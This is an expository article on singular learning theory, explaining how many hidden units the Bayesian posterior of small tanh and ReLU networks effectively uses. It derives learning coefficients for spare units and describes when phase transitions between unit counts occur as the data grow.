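# How many hidden units a small tanh or ReLU network's posterior uses, and when that number changes

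## The networks, the posterior and what it means to use a hidden unit

In a neural network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit applies a fixed nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. More units allow more complicated functions, but a network need not use all the units it has. A network with ten hidden units can compute a function that needs only three, in which case the extra seven duplicate other units, cancel each other or contribute nothing.

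Bayesian learning uses a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing a single best one. The distribution before seeing the data is the prior, and updating it on the data gives the posterior. We can then measure what share of the posterior lies on settings that use three hidden units and what share lies on settings that use four. These shares depend on the amount of data and the function to be learned, and they can change quite abruptly. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same predictions, provides the tools for working out when they change. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (Watanabe, 2024) gives a compact account of the theory.

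### The network and its posterior

A two-layer network (one hidden layer, one output layer) with h hidden units computes

f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ σ(bᵢ·x + dᵢ),

where the sum runs over the units. Unit i has incoming weights bᵢ, a bias dᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and c is the bias of the output. The function σ( ) is either tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, or ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. The letter w stands for all the weights and biases together. With a single input there are 3h + 1 of them.

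The data are n pairs of an input x and an output y, where y is the value of some true function at x plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². (This σ is unrelated to the activation function, written σ(·).) Lₙ(w) is the average, over the data, of minus the log probability that the network with weights w assigns to the observed outputs. Because the noise is Gaussian, Lₙ(w) is the mean squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant. The posterior density is the prior density φ(w) times exp(−nLₙ(w)), rescaled to integrate to one. A common prior is a normal distribution centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable.

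The average of Lₙ over data sets, L(w), is the sum of a noise term that doesn't depend on w and the Kullback–Leibler divergence K(w) from the truth to the model. Two normal distributions with the same variance σ² and means δ apart have divergence δ²/(2σ²), so K(w) is the mean squared difference between f and the true function, divided by 2σ². It is zero exactly when the network reproduces the truth on the inputs that can occur. If we ignore sampling fluctuations, the posterior density is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nK(w)), and most of what follows is based on this expression.

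If some w has K(w) = 0, the truth is realisable. The easy way to arrange this is to generate the data with a teacher network of m units and use a student network of the same kind with at least m units. Carroll analyses small ReLU networks in this set-up. When the student has more than m units, a continuum of parameter settings reproduces the teacher exactly.

### Counting the units in use

How many units does a given setting use? Counting the nonzero weights will not answer that. Take a tanh network with one input and two hidden units:

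f(x) = c + 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(2x + 1).

The tanh network c + 3 tanh(2x + 1) − tanh(2x + 1), with c nonzero, has two hidden units and no zero weights, but a single unit can compute the same function, c + 2 tanh(2x + 1). If the second outgoing weight is −3 instead of −1, the two units cancel and the output is c for every input, which requires no hidden units.

The effective hidden-unit count handles these cases correctly. It is the smallest number of hidden units with which a network of the same kind could compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, calls it the rank and gives a fast procedure for finding it in tanh networks. The procedure discards units whose incoming weights are zero, groups the units that compute the same thing up to sign, adds up the outgoing weights within each group with the appropriate signs, and counts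 the groups with a nonzero total. In ReLU networks, units can also be redundant for other reasons, such as never switching on.

In a tanh network, settings whose count is below h satisfy exact equations, such as b₁ = b₂ and d₁ = d₂, so they occupy zero volume in weight space. A posterior with a density gives them probability zero, and in practice a sampler will never return one, though it often returns a setting very close to one. ReLU networks are a partial exception. A ReLU unit never switches on if bᵢ·x + dᵢ is negative for every input that can occur. When the inputs are bounded, the settings that satisfy this inequality fill a positive volume, so a sampler can return them exactly. But a zero outgoing weight, or an exact match between two units that do switch on and off, still requires an equation. The count therefore needs a tolerance to be of much use for describing samples from either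 kind of network.

Farrugia-Roberts supplies one version, the proximate rank: the lowest rank that any setting attains if each weight may move by at most some ε. Suppose a sampler returns

f(x) = c + 3 tanh(2x + 1) − 3.04 tanh(2.03x + 0.98).

For ε below 0.015, the count is two. At 0.015 the incoming weights can be made to agree, and the count drops to one. At 0.02 the outgoing weights can also be made to cancel, and the count drops to zero. The count depends on ε, and no single value is right on its own. The function stays within about 0.12 of the constant c. If the true function is that constant and the noise has variance 1, then K at these weights is below 0.0073, and nK stays under 1 for the first 130 or so observations. Up to that point, the data hardly distinguish this network from one with no hidden units.

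Nearby weights give similar functions, but two networks with quite dissimilar weights can also compute similar functions, as Farrugia-Roberts points out. A tolerance on weights may therefore exclude a network that a tolerance on the function would include. Deciding whether the proximate rank falls below a given number is NP-complete, so the rank is hard to compute in the worst case, though this hardly matters for two or three units.

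### Volume near a solution

In a tanh network with more units than it needs, the weight settings that use exactly one unit have total probability zero, but the region around them may hold nearly all of the posterior. Whether it does depends on the volume of nearby weights with small K(w), which the learning coefficient λ measures. As ε shrinks, the volume of the set where K(w) is below ε shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, sometimes multiplied by a power of log(1/ε), so a smaller λ means more volume. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) interprets λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted error halves.

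With one weight w, K = w² is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. K = w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and is below ε when |w| is below ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

With two weights a and b, the ordinary case is a bowl, K = a² + b². The set where K is below ε is then a disc of area πε, and λ = 1. The form K = (ab)² appears as soon as a network has a spare unit. For example, if the true function is zero and the model is a single tanh unit without biases, a tanh(bx), then for small b the output is about abx, so K is proportional to (ab)². It is zero along two crossing lines, a = 0 and b = 0. If both weights range from −1 to 1, the share of the square in which (ab)² is below ε is ε^(1/2) × (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So λ is 1/2, half its value for the bowl, and the logarithm adds a little more volume around the crossing.

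| K | Weights | λ | Share of volume with K < 10⁻⁴ | Share with K < 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1 | 1/4 | 10% | 1% |
| a² + b² | 2 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |
| (ab)² | 2 | 1/2, with a logarithm | 5.6% | 0.1% |

Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and K curves upwards in every direction around its minimum. (Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix is positive definite.) Every regular model behaves like the bowl, and its λ is half the number of parameters. Networks with hidden layers are not regular, and their λ can be much smaller. Counting only the directions in which K curves does not fix the rule. At the crossing point of (ab)², all the second derivatives are zero, so this count would give no effective parameters, even though moving a and b together changes the function.

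The local learning coefficient is the same exponent computed in a small ball around one chosen setting of the weights. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains, the exponent for a larger region is the smallest local value among its best-fitting points, because a term like ε^(1/4) is much larger than one like ε^(1/2) when ε is small.

A low learning coefficient λ does not imply that the function is simple. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived model that has a single weight w between 0 and 1 and computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 at the identity and 1/16 at the lookup table, so a much wider range of weights gives nearly the lookup table than nearly the identity. Networks with few effective units do tend to have low λ, but this depends on how the networks turn weights into functions and has to be calculated for each kind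 of network.

### Free energy, phases and transitions

To connect volume with the posterior, integrate φ(w) exp(−nLₙ(w)) over all weights. The result is the marginal likelihood, and minus its logarithm is the free energy. The factor exp(−nK(w)) is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is many times 1/n. In the realisable case the integral is therefore roughly the volume of the set with K below 1/n, apart from a factor that is the same for every w. That volume goes as n to the power −λ, and minus its logarithm is λ log n. Watanabe's expansion makes this precise and covers the unrealisable case too:

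free energy ≈ nL + λ log n,

with L taken at the best-fitting weights. The corrections are a log log n term, when the volume law has a logarithm in it, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. For a regular model λ log n is the familiar penalty of the Bayesian information criterion, half the number of parameters times log n.

The result requires K to be an analytic function of the weights. This holds for tanh networks but generally not for ReLU networks, because ReLU has a kink. The result also requires that the log likelihood ratio not vary too much relative to its mean. Lau and colleagues note that this second condition holds automatically when the truth is realisable, but that it is unclear how reasonable it is for real data.

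The same expansion holds region by region. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, divide weight space into finitely many regions, each with its best-fitting weights in its interior, and give each region a free energy of its own:

free energy of region ≈ nL + λ log n + constant,

where L and λ now belong to the region's own best weights. A region's posterior mass is proportional to the exponential of minus its free energy, so a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1. For counting hidden units, the natural regions gather the settings that have the same effective hidden-unit count, within a tolerance. Each such region is a phase. A transition is a change in which phase holds most of the posterior.

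Now compare a phase with few units in use and a phase with more, when the truth needs more. The few-unit phase fits worse, by some amount ΔK. But its spare units leave weights free to move without changing the function, and in the simplest cases each free direction takes 1/2 off λ. So the many-unit phase has the higher λ, by Δλ say. Its advantage in fit is nΔK and its disadvantage in volume is Δλ log n. When n is small the volume term can be the larger, and the posterior sits on networks too small to be right. Since n outgrows log n, the better fit takes over in the end. Without the constants, the change comes where

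n / log n = Δλ / ΔK.

If the few-unit phase can represent the truth exactly, ΔK is zero and more data only increases that phase's share of the posterior.

One can check this by direct integration in a one-weight example from the essay *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*. Let K = (w + 1)²(w − 1)⁴, with a uniform prior from −2 to 2. Both w = −1 and w = 1 reproduce the truth, with λ = 1/2 at the first and 1/4 at the second. At every sample size, more of the posterior mass lies near the flatter point, w = 1, by roughly nine to one at n = 100 and twenty-nine to one at n = 10,000. If w = 1 is made slightly wrong, by adding 0.01 to K in its neighbourhood, the formula above gives a transition to w = −1 at about n = 120. Integrating around each point instead gives about n = 240.

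This factor of two arises in about the simplest possible case, and it comes entirely from the constants that the formula leaves out. Those constants also matter for networks. Chen and colleagues stress that the expansion applies to large n, while a transition compares free energies at a particular n, which may be modest. They also stress that theory alone may not settle whether the comparison is valid at that n. Predicted transition points therefore need to be checked against samples.

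The phase that holds most of the posterior need not be the one that predicts best. The expected error of predictions averaged over the posterior within one phase is about K + λ/n, so the larger phase predicts better once nΔK exceeds Δλ. Most of the posterior moves to that phase only when nΔK reaches Δλ log n. Between these two thresholds, the few-unit phase holds most of the posterior although the larger one would predict better.

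### What can drive a transition

Sample size is the most obvious influence on how many hidden units the posterior uses. Doubling the noise variance σ² has the same effect as throwing away half the data, because it halves K everywhere and the averaged posterior depends on n and K only through their product.

Changing the true function at a fixed n can also change how many hidden units the posterior uses, because it changes ΔK. Suppose the true function is a teacher network with two hidden units. When the two units have the same incoming weights, one unit suffices and ΔK is zero. As the weights move apart, ΔK grows, and near ΔK = Δλ log n / n the posterior switches to the two-unit phase.

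The prior mainly affects the constants in a phase's free energy. A normal prior with standard deviation s adds |w|²/2s², where w is the phase's best weights, so a narrow prior penalizes phases that need large weights. The prior can do more in other models. Watanabe cites mixture models, which describe data as a blend of several distributions, where changing the prior on the proportions switches the posterior between phases with different learning coefficients.

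This list omits the number of gradient descent steps because training moves a single setting of the weights across a loss surface that the data have already fixed, and the posterior for those data stays the same. Training curves also show plateaus and sudden drops that people call phase transitions. But Chen and colleagues state that the two kinds of transition need not be related, since the posterior can shift from one phase to another while a high barrier between them keeps gradient descent from ever crossing.

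## Tanh networks: wasted units and their learning coefficients

The learning coefficient λ of a phase with spare units depends on how freely the parameters of those units can vary without changing the function the network computes. Tanh networks are a good place to start because all the ways a unit can be wasted in them are known.

### Every way to waste a unit

Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, sets out four conditions for the network f(x) = c + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + dᵢ). At least one unit is spare if any of them holds:

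- aᵢ = 0. The unit has no effect on the output.
- bᵢ = 0. The unit adds the same constant for every input, which the output bias c could supply.
- (bᵢ, dᵢ) = (bⱼ, dⱼ). The two units compute the same function.
- (bᵢ, dᵢ) = −(bⱼ, dⱼ). Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the two units compute the same function with opposite signs.

The first two conditions describe zero-weight units and the last two describe duplicates. Sussmann proved in 1992 that a tanh network meeting none of the four conditions needs all its units.

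Sussmann also showed that when a network has no spare units, we can change its weights without changing its function only by swapping units or reversing the sign of all of a unit's weights. So exactly eight settings of a two-unit network compute a given function that needs both units, and they are isolated from each other.

A single spare unit connects such isolated settings. Suppose the true function is 2 tanh(x) and the student, without biases, has a₁ = 2, b₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 5. We can move b₂ from 5 to 1 without changing the function, because a₂ is zero. The units are now duplicates, so we can shift outgoing weight from the first to the second, keeping a₁ + a₂ = 2. Once a₁ reaches zero, b₁ can take any value. The units have exchanged roles, and the function never changed. Farrugia-Roberts proves that whenever a network has a spare unit, a path of straight segments like this one joins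 any two settings that compute the same function. If at least half the units are spare, seven segments are always enough.

Zero-weight units and duplicate units therefore belong to the same phase. The phase's λ is the smallest local λ on this connected set, so we have to compute the local λ for both kinds of unit.

### One spare unit, by hand

Take one input, one output and no biases:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + a₂ tanh(b₂x),

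and let the true function be A tanh(Bx), with A and B nonzero. Two facts make the calculation short. Multiplying K by a constant does not change λ. And if K is a sum of terms that involve separate weights, their λ values add, as in the bowl a² + b², where 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

Suppose first that unit 1 does the work and unit 2 has both weights near zero. For small changes in the weights, the error in the output is

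(a₁ − A) tanh(Bx) + A(b₁ − B) x tanh′(Bx) + a₂b₂ x,

plus smaller terms. The three functions of x are linearly independent, so an error in one cannot make up for an error in another. K therefore behaves like (a₁ − A)² + (b₁ − B)² + (a₂b₂)². Each of the first two terms contributes 1/2. The third is the crossing (ab)² from the single-unit example, which contributes 1/2 and a logarithm. The total is λ = 3/2. Elsewhere on the zero-weight lines, for example at a₂ = 0 and b₂ = 5, K curves upwards in three directions and is flat in the fourth, so λ is again 3/2, without the logarithm.

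Now suppose that the units are duplicates, with b₁ = b₂ = B and a₁ + a₂ = A. If the incoming weights move slightly apart, we can expand the output around their weighted average b̄ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)/(a₁ + a₂):

f(x) ≈ (a₁ + a₂) tanh(b̄x) + ½ · a₁a₂/(a₁ + a₂) · (b₂ − b₁)² x² tanh″(b̄x).

The average incoming weight absorbs the first-order term in b₂ − b₁. This leaves an error in the total outgoing weight, an error in the average incoming weight, and a remainder of order a₂(b₂ − b₁)². The remainder is squared in K, so for a fixed nonzero a₂ it behaves like a fourth power of b₂ − b₁ and contributes only 1/4 to λ. Therefore λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. Letting a₂ go to zero does not change this value.

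If the true function is 2 tanh(x), the network tanh(0.9x) + tanh(1.1x) differs from it by at most about 0.0075. Moving only one incoming weight by 0.2 gives tanh(x) + tanh(1.2x), which has a maximum error of about 0.08.

Duplicates therefore have the smaller λ, so the one-unit phase has λ = 5/4, and with enough data most of its posterior mass lies near duplicates. The mass near duplicates shrinks as n^(−5/4), and the mass near the zero-weight crossing shrinks as n^(−3/2) log n. Their ratio is n^(1/4)/log n, times a constant that depends on the prior and the true function. Without the constant, the ratio is 0.7 at n = 100, 1.1 at n = 10,000 and 2.3 at a million. At ordinary sample sizes, the constant therefore largely determines whether a sampler mostly finds duplicates or networks near the zero-weight crossing.

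Biases remove the advantage of duplicates. With biases on the hidden units and the output, duplicates must match in both b and d, and the remainder becomes a₂ times the squared distance between two points in the (b, d) plane. A fourth power of distance contributes 1/4 to λ on a line but 1/2 in a plane, so the spare unit now adds 1/2 as a duplicate, the same as with a zero weight. The unit in use and the output bias have four weights and contribute 2. Both configurations therefore have λ = 5/2, whereas a regular model with seven weights would have 7/2.

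### A true function that needs no units, or two

If the true function needs both units, all four weights must be correct. K has a nondegenerate quadratic minimum at each of the eight solutions, so λ = 2.

If the true function is zero, both units are spare. Each of them alone would cost 1/2, so we might expect λ = 1, but the answer is 2/3. To see why, fix the outgoing weights at 2 and 1 and let the incoming weights be small. Since tanh(z) ≈ z − z³/3, the output is roughly

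(2b₁ + b₂) x − (2b₁³ + b₂³) x³/3.

Keeping the first coefficient near zero contributes 1/2 to the learning coefficient. Along the line b₂ = −2b₁, the output is only 2b₁³x³, so K is proportional to b₁⁶, which contributes another 1/6. The learning coefficient is therefore 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. Nearly any other pair of outgoing weights gives the same result.

The saving arises because units with small incoming weights are almost linear. Two such units are nearly proportional to each other, so they can nearly cancel without either having a zero weight. These settings satisfy none of Sussmann's four conditions, but they make up most of the volume in which K is small.

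| True function | Where the two student units are | K behaves like | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | both incoming weights near zero | u² + b⁶ | 2/3 |
| one unit | both on the true unit (duplicates) | u² + v² + t⁴ | 5/4 |
| one unit | one on the true unit, the other with zero weights | u² + v² + (ab)² | 3/2 |
| two units | one on each true unit | four separate squares | 2 |

In the table, u and v are errors in a combination of weights, and t is the gap b₂ − b₁. The calculation for duplicates assumes that a single unit can reproduce the truth. If it can't, the remaining error changes how K depends on t.

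### Exact values for one input

The first general result was an upper bound. Watanabe (2001), in *Learning efficiency of redundant neural networks in Bayesian estimation*, considered a student that contains the true network and proved that λ is at most half of

(true hidden units) × (inputs + outputs) + R,

where R is far smaller than the number of redundant weights.

Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning in Wide Neural Networks*, restates the argument for the case where the true function is zero. The steps are to consider only incoming weights smaller than n^(−t), for some t between 0 and 1, integrate over the outgoing weights exactly, and choose the best t.

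With two units, the best choice is t = 1/6. Confining two incoming weights to size n^(−1/6) multiplies the volume by n^(−1/3). To fit the data, the coefficient of x, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, must also be below about n^(−1/2). Because the incoming weights are already small, this restricts one combination of the outgoing weights to a range of n^(−1/3). The coefficient of x³ is already of size n^(−1/2), so it adds no restriction. Multiplying the two factors gives a volume of n^(−2/3), which matches the 2/3 found above. For one input and one output, Watanabe simplifies the bound for h units to √h/2.

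*Log canonical threshold of Vandermonde matrix type singularities and learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2008) gives exact values of λ for networks with one input. In algebraic geometry, λ is called the log canonical threshold. A Vandermonde matrix is a table of successive powers of several numbers, and it appears here because expanding the tanh units produces successive powers of the incoming weights. Aoyagi transforms the weights repeatedly until K becomes a product of powers, from which λ can be read off.

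The first of Aoyagi's theorems is a sum rule. Sort the student's units into groups according to the true unit whose incoming weight they match, ignoring sign, with a separate group for units whose incoming weights are zero. The λ of the whole network at that setting is the sum of the groups' contributions. The second theorem gives those contributions. With one output, a group of j units on the same true unit contributes

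1/2 + (k(k + 1) + 2j) / (4(k + 1)),

where k is the largest whole number for which k(k + 1) is at most 2j. This is 1 for a single unit and 5/4 for a pair. Two student units on different true units therefore give 1 + 1 = 2, and one unit on a true unit beside one with zero incoming weight gives 1 + 1/2 = 3/2.

Student units may also match each other without matching any true unit, and their outgoing weights then have to cancel. Such a pair adds 1 to the learning coefficient, while a pair whose incoming weights are both zero adds 2/3. Exact cancellation between units with large incoming weights is therefore a relatively rare kind of waste.

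When the true function is zero, all h units can sit in the zero group, and the result is a closed formula:

λ = (h + ⌊√h⌋² + ⌊√h⌋) / (4⌊√h⌋ + 2),

where ⌊√h⌋ is the square root of h rounded down. Watanabe attributes it to a 2005 paper by Aoyagi and Watanabe. The table compares it with the bound √h/2, with a network whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed, and with a regular model that has the same 2h weights.

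| Hidden units h | λ, exact | Bound √h/2 | λ with incoming weights fixed | λ of a regular model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.707 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 5/6 = 0.833 | 0.866 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 = 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 11/10 = 1.100 | 1.118 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6/5 = 1.200 | 1.225 | 3.0 | 6 |
| 7 | 13/10 = 1.300 | 1.323 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 8 | 7/5 = 1.400 | 1.414 | 4.0 | 8 |
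| 9 | 3/2 = 1.500 | 1.500 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 11/7 = 1.571 | 1.581 | 5.0 | 10 |

The bound is exact whenever h is a perfect square and is never far off. As the network grows, each spare unit adds very little to λ. A hundred spare units together have λ = 5, the same as a regular model with ten weights.

The column for fixed incoming weights comes from Watanabe's comparison of two ways to train a network. With the incoming weights fixed, only the h outgoing weights are learned, the model is regular, and λ is h/2. Learning the incoming weights as well doubles the number of learned weights but lowers λ. A lower λ also means a lower prediction error here, so the network predicts better when it learns both sets of weights. When the incoming weights are free, the posterior can concentrate where the units are nearly proportional to each other and few combinations of outgoing weights matter. Random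 fixed incoming weights keep the units distinct, so the data have to determine every outgoing weight.

### A shop rule for other activations

These exact results depend on algebra specific to each model. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives a single upper bound on λ for two-layer networks without biases whose activation function is analytic and zero at zero, with extra restrictions for polynomial activations.

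The starting point is a setting of the weights that reproduces the truth. Let r be the number of independent directions in which K curves upwards there, which is the rank of the Fisher information matrix. Then expand what the spare units would add to the output as their weights move. Near zero, spare tanh units add

(Σ aᵢbᵢ) x − (Σ aᵢbᵢ³) x³/3 + …

Each term of the expansion is an item in the shop:

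- The price of an item is the power of b in it. For tanh units near zero the prices are 1, 3, 5 and so on.
- The stock is the number of items at each price. With one input and one output there is one of each.
- The demand is the number of outgoing weights on the spare units.
- The budget is the number of incoming weights on the spare units.

A shopper buys the cheapest items first, never more than the demand, and may spend the last of the budget on a fraction of an item. The bound is

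λ ≤ ½ (r + number of items bought).

In symbols, suppose the shopper can afford every item wanted from the cheaper shelves, S items in all, at a total price of C. If the budget is β and the next price is p, then

λ ≤ r/2 + ½ (S + (β − C)/p).

If the budget covers the whole demand, S equals the demand and the fraction disappears.

A term with a higher power of b restricts the weights less, so it adds less to the learning coefficient. *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities* (Graziani, 2026), which studies networks with polynomial activations, includes a one-unit example of this. In the present notation, the network computes a(bx)^p, the true function is zero and λ = 1/(2p). With p = 1, λ is 1/2. With p = 3, K is proportional to (ab³)² and λ is a third of that, 1/6, because the output is already tiny at moderate values of b and a wider range of weights therefore comes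 close to the true function.

If the true function is zero, it needs no hidden units (r = 0), so both units of a two-unit network are spare. The rule assigns these 2 units to terms in order of size. The first term takes 1 unit. The second would take 3, but only 1 is left, so it counts as 1/3. The total is 4/3, and the learning coefficient λ is at most half of that, or 2/3.

For a one-unit truth, r is 2 and the spare unit adds a budget of 1 and a demand of 1. A term of order k uses k units of the budget. With zero weights, the budget covers one first-order term, so λ is at most ½(2 + 1) = 3/2. With duplicates, the average incoming weight absorbs the first-order term, which leaves terms of order 2, 3, 4 and so on. The budget then covers half of a second-order term, so λ is at most ½(2 + 1/2) = 5/4. All three values agree with hand calculations.

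The same reasoning explains the closed formula for a zero truth. The first k odd numbers add up to k², so h covers ⌊√h⌋ whole items, and any remainder covers part of the next item, which requires 2⌊√h⌋ + 1. The formula is half the number of items covered, counting the partial item as a fraction.

In general, the rule gives only an upper bound on λ. Its proof covers regions where the spare outgoing weights can independently adjust every term the rule counts. They lose that independence where a spare incoming weight is zero, or where two of them are equal or opposite. The proof does not examine those places, so λ could in principle be lower than the bound. When there are no such places, the bound is exact. This holds for both configurations of the two-unit network with a one-unit truth, where only one spare outgoing weight has to adjust. Kurumadani's worked example has four tanh units and a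 one-unit truth, with the three spare units at zero weights. The rule counts one term in full and two thirds of the next, so λ there is at most 11/6.

The gap in the proof does not matter for tanh networks with one input. Kurumadani finds that the bounds agree with Aoyagi's exact values.

### Duplicates or zero weights

For networks with one input and more than one spare unit, Kurumadani compares two configurations. In one, all the spare units have zero weights. In the other, they all duplicate the same true unit's incoming weight and have zero outgoing weights. For tanh networks with one output and up to nine spare units, duplicates still have the lower or equal bound on the learning coefficient. The table gives the values for a true network with one hidden unit.

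| Spare units | λ with zero weights | λ with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.667 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.833 | 1.667 |
| 4 | 2.000 | 1.833 |
| 5 | 2.100 | 2.000 |
| 6 | 2.200 | 2.125 |
| 7 | 2.300 | 2.250 |
| 8 | 2.400 | 2.375 |
| 9 | 2.500 | 2.500 |
| 10 | 2.571 | 2.600 |

The first increase of 1/2 in λ takes 1 wasted unit at zero weights and 2 at duplicates, so λ is lower at duplicates when few units are wasted. At zero weights, each further increase of 1/2 takes 2 more units than the one before, because tanh has only odd powers in its expansion around zero. At duplicates it takes only 1 more, because an expansion around a nonzero point has every power. λ is therefore the same for both at 9 wasted units, after three increases (1 + 3 + 5 at zero weights and 2 + 3 + 4 at duplicates). Beyond 9, λ is lower at zero weights.

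The number of spare units at which the switch happens depends on the activation function. The expansion of the swish function, x/(1 + e^(−x)), contains the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and with one output, duplicates have a lower or equal learning coefficient up to 17 spare units. The expansion of e^x − 1 contains every power, and the coefficient for duplicates is never higher.

Aoyagi's sum rule shows that mixing the two, with some spare units at zero and others spread over several true units, does not lower λ further. Within a group, each further unit adds no more to λ than the one before it, so starting a second group of spares never gives a lower λ than enlarging the first. The λ of the whole phase is therefore the smaller of the two values in each row.

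These differences are mostly too small to matter in practice. With eight spare units the two values differ by 0.025, which at n = 10,000 changes the odds between the two configurations by a factor of about 1.3. The constants can easily outweigh that, so a sampler that finds mostly zero-weight units in such a network would not contradict the theory. For transitions between phases, it matters more that even the first spare unit adds only 1/4 to the learning coefficient, while a unit in use adds 1.

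### Several inputs

With more inputs, a tanh unit's Taylor expansion has more terms of each odd degree. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ give two terms of degree 1 and four of degree 3: x₁³, x₁²x₂, x₁x₂² and x₂³. Each spare unit also has more incoming weights, one for each input.

For a single spare unit and one output, we can still do the calculation by hand. A duplicate must now match a true unit in two or more incoming weights, so the remainder is a₂ times a squared distance in two or more dimensions. As with biases, this raises the amount a duplicate adds to λ to 1/2, the same as for a zero-weight unit. The lower λ of duplicates in small networks therefore depends on each unit having only one incoming weight and no bias.

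Exact learning coefficients are scarce for larger networks. Aoyagi reports explicit values for any number of inputs and outputs, but only for at most two hidden units. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) describes later results as a mixture of exact values and bounds. Exact values are hard to obtain partly because the solutions are not isolated points, and partly because algebraic geometers have mostly studied these coefficients over the complex numbers, where they behave differently.

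Kurumadani's bound covers several inputs, but it is not always tight. The known exception is the linear network, with activation σ(x) = x. With d inputs, d hidden units, d outputs and a true function of zero, the bound is d²/2, but the exact value is 3d²/8 when d is even and (3d² + 1)/8 when d is odd. For d = 2, the bound is 2 and the exact value is 3/2. The bound is calculated at a setting where all the weights are zero, and the lower values come from places that the proof leaves out. Nobody has shown whether tanh networks with several inputs have a similar gap. The bound also has conditions on the inputs. A bias is the same as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and Kurumadani sets aside degenerate inputs of this kind for separate treatment.

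Watanabe offers a simpler formula for a true function of zero, intended for networks with many more hidden units than inputs or outputs. With M inputs and N outputs, λ is at most

(M/2) · (2Nh^M / (M − 1)!)^(1/(M + 1)).

For a fixed number of inputs, this again grows more slowly than the number of hidden units. But the formula is loose. With two inputs, one output and 100 hidden units, it gives 27.1, while the shop rule gives 15.5. Under that rule, a budget of 200 buys the 30 items priced from 1 to 9 and most of one priced at 11. Fixed incoming weights would give 50.

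The formula also needs more hidden units than its main example has. For 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, Watanabe gives a bound of 13,737, compared with 500,000 when the incoming weights are fixed. But the derivation replaces the stepwise increase in the degree of the terms with a smooth curve, which is reasonable only if the calculation reaches many degrees. Here it stops at the second, degree 3, because there are millions of terms of that degree. Evaluating the 2001 bound behind the formula directly at these sizes gives 170,000. This is still well below the bound for fixed incoming weights, but by a factor of three instead of thirty-six.

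## ReLU networks: wasted units and their learning coefficients

A ReLU unit outputs zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other. The boundary is the set of inputs where bᵢ·x + dᵢ = 0, which is a point if inputs are one-dimensional and a line if they are two-dimensional. A two-layer ReLU network therefore computes a function made of linear pieces that meet at folds, and every fold lies on some unit's boundary. Which units the network wastes depends mostly on where these boundaries lie.

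### Weights that compute the same function

Permuting the units of any ReLU network preserves its function. So does multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number, as in 2 ReLU(x) = ReLU(2x). Because of this rescaling, the solutions of a ReLU network are never isolated points, even when the network has no spare units. Each unit in use has one free direction, which lowers λ by 1/2.

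Other changes preserve the function only at particular weights. Carroll classifies them for a student with more units than the teacher, assuming that every point of the plane can occur as an input, that no smaller network computes the true function, and that the teacher's units all have different boundaries. There are three kinds:

- **Zero-weight units.** As in a tanh network, either the outgoing weight or all the incoming weights are zero.
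- **Coinciding boundaries.** Several student units can share the boundary of one true unit, and then only their combined slope matters. For example, ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) = 3 ReLU(x − 1).
- **Orientation reversal.** Some units can switch on at the opposite side of their boundaries.

Orientation reversal relies on the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Turning unit i around therefore changes the output by a linear function, aᵢ(bᵢ·x + dᵢ). If we turn several units around and their weighted gradients aᵢbᵢ sum to zero, these linear functions add up to a constant, and the output bias can absorb it. In Carroll's example,

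ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) + 2 = ReLU(−x + 1) + ReLU(x + 1).

Both sides equal 2 between −1 and 1 and rise with slope 1 moving away from that interval in either direction. Within the interval, neither unit on the left-hand side of the equation is on, while both units on the right-hand side are on and their slopes cancel. Reversal wastes no units, but it gives the same function a second family of solutions.

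Carroll's list is complete when the student has one spare unit. Two spare units can also share a boundary that the true function does not have, and cancel each other there. *Notes on the Symmetries of 2-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Petzka, Trimmel and Sminchisescu) gives a full classification for unbounded inputs, including pairs of units that are active on opposite sides of the same boundary. Such a pair can compute a linear function, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Three such pairs, computing x, y and −(x + y), add up to zero. None of the six units has a zero weight, and no two compute positive multiples of the same function, yet removing all six would leave the network's function unchanged.

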